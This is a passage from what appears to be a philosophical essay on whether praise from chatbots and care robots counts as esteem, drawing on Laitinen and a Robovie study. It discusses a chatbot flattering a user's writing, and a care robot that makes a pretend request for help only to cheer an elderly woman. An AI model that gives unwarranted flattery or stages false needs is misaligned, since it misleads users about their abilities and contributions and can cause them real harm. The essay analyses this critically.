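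But this makes the praise valuable in the way a good night's sleep is, without making it esteem. Dev wanted to know whether he could write. If the encouragement leads him to give up his job for a talent he does not have, the same feeling has harmed him. On Laitinen's distinction, Dev *gets* recognition only from someone he takes to be a competent judge. If he wrongly takes the chatbot to be one, he has the experience of getting esteem, but nobody has given it.

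In *Robots and Human Sociality* (2016), Laitinen also connects robots with the social bases of self-esteem, one of which is having something to contribute that other people need. A care robot that does everything for a retired teacher may take that away from her, however warmly it compliments her. Designers could make the robot ask for her help. Robovie asked 90 children to move a ball out of its way, and all of them did. But if the robot needs no help and its request serves only to cheer her up, she has contributed nothing, and she may feel foolish when she finds out. She would be contributing something if she taught the robot the dialect of her village and the night staff could then understand the old man in the next room.
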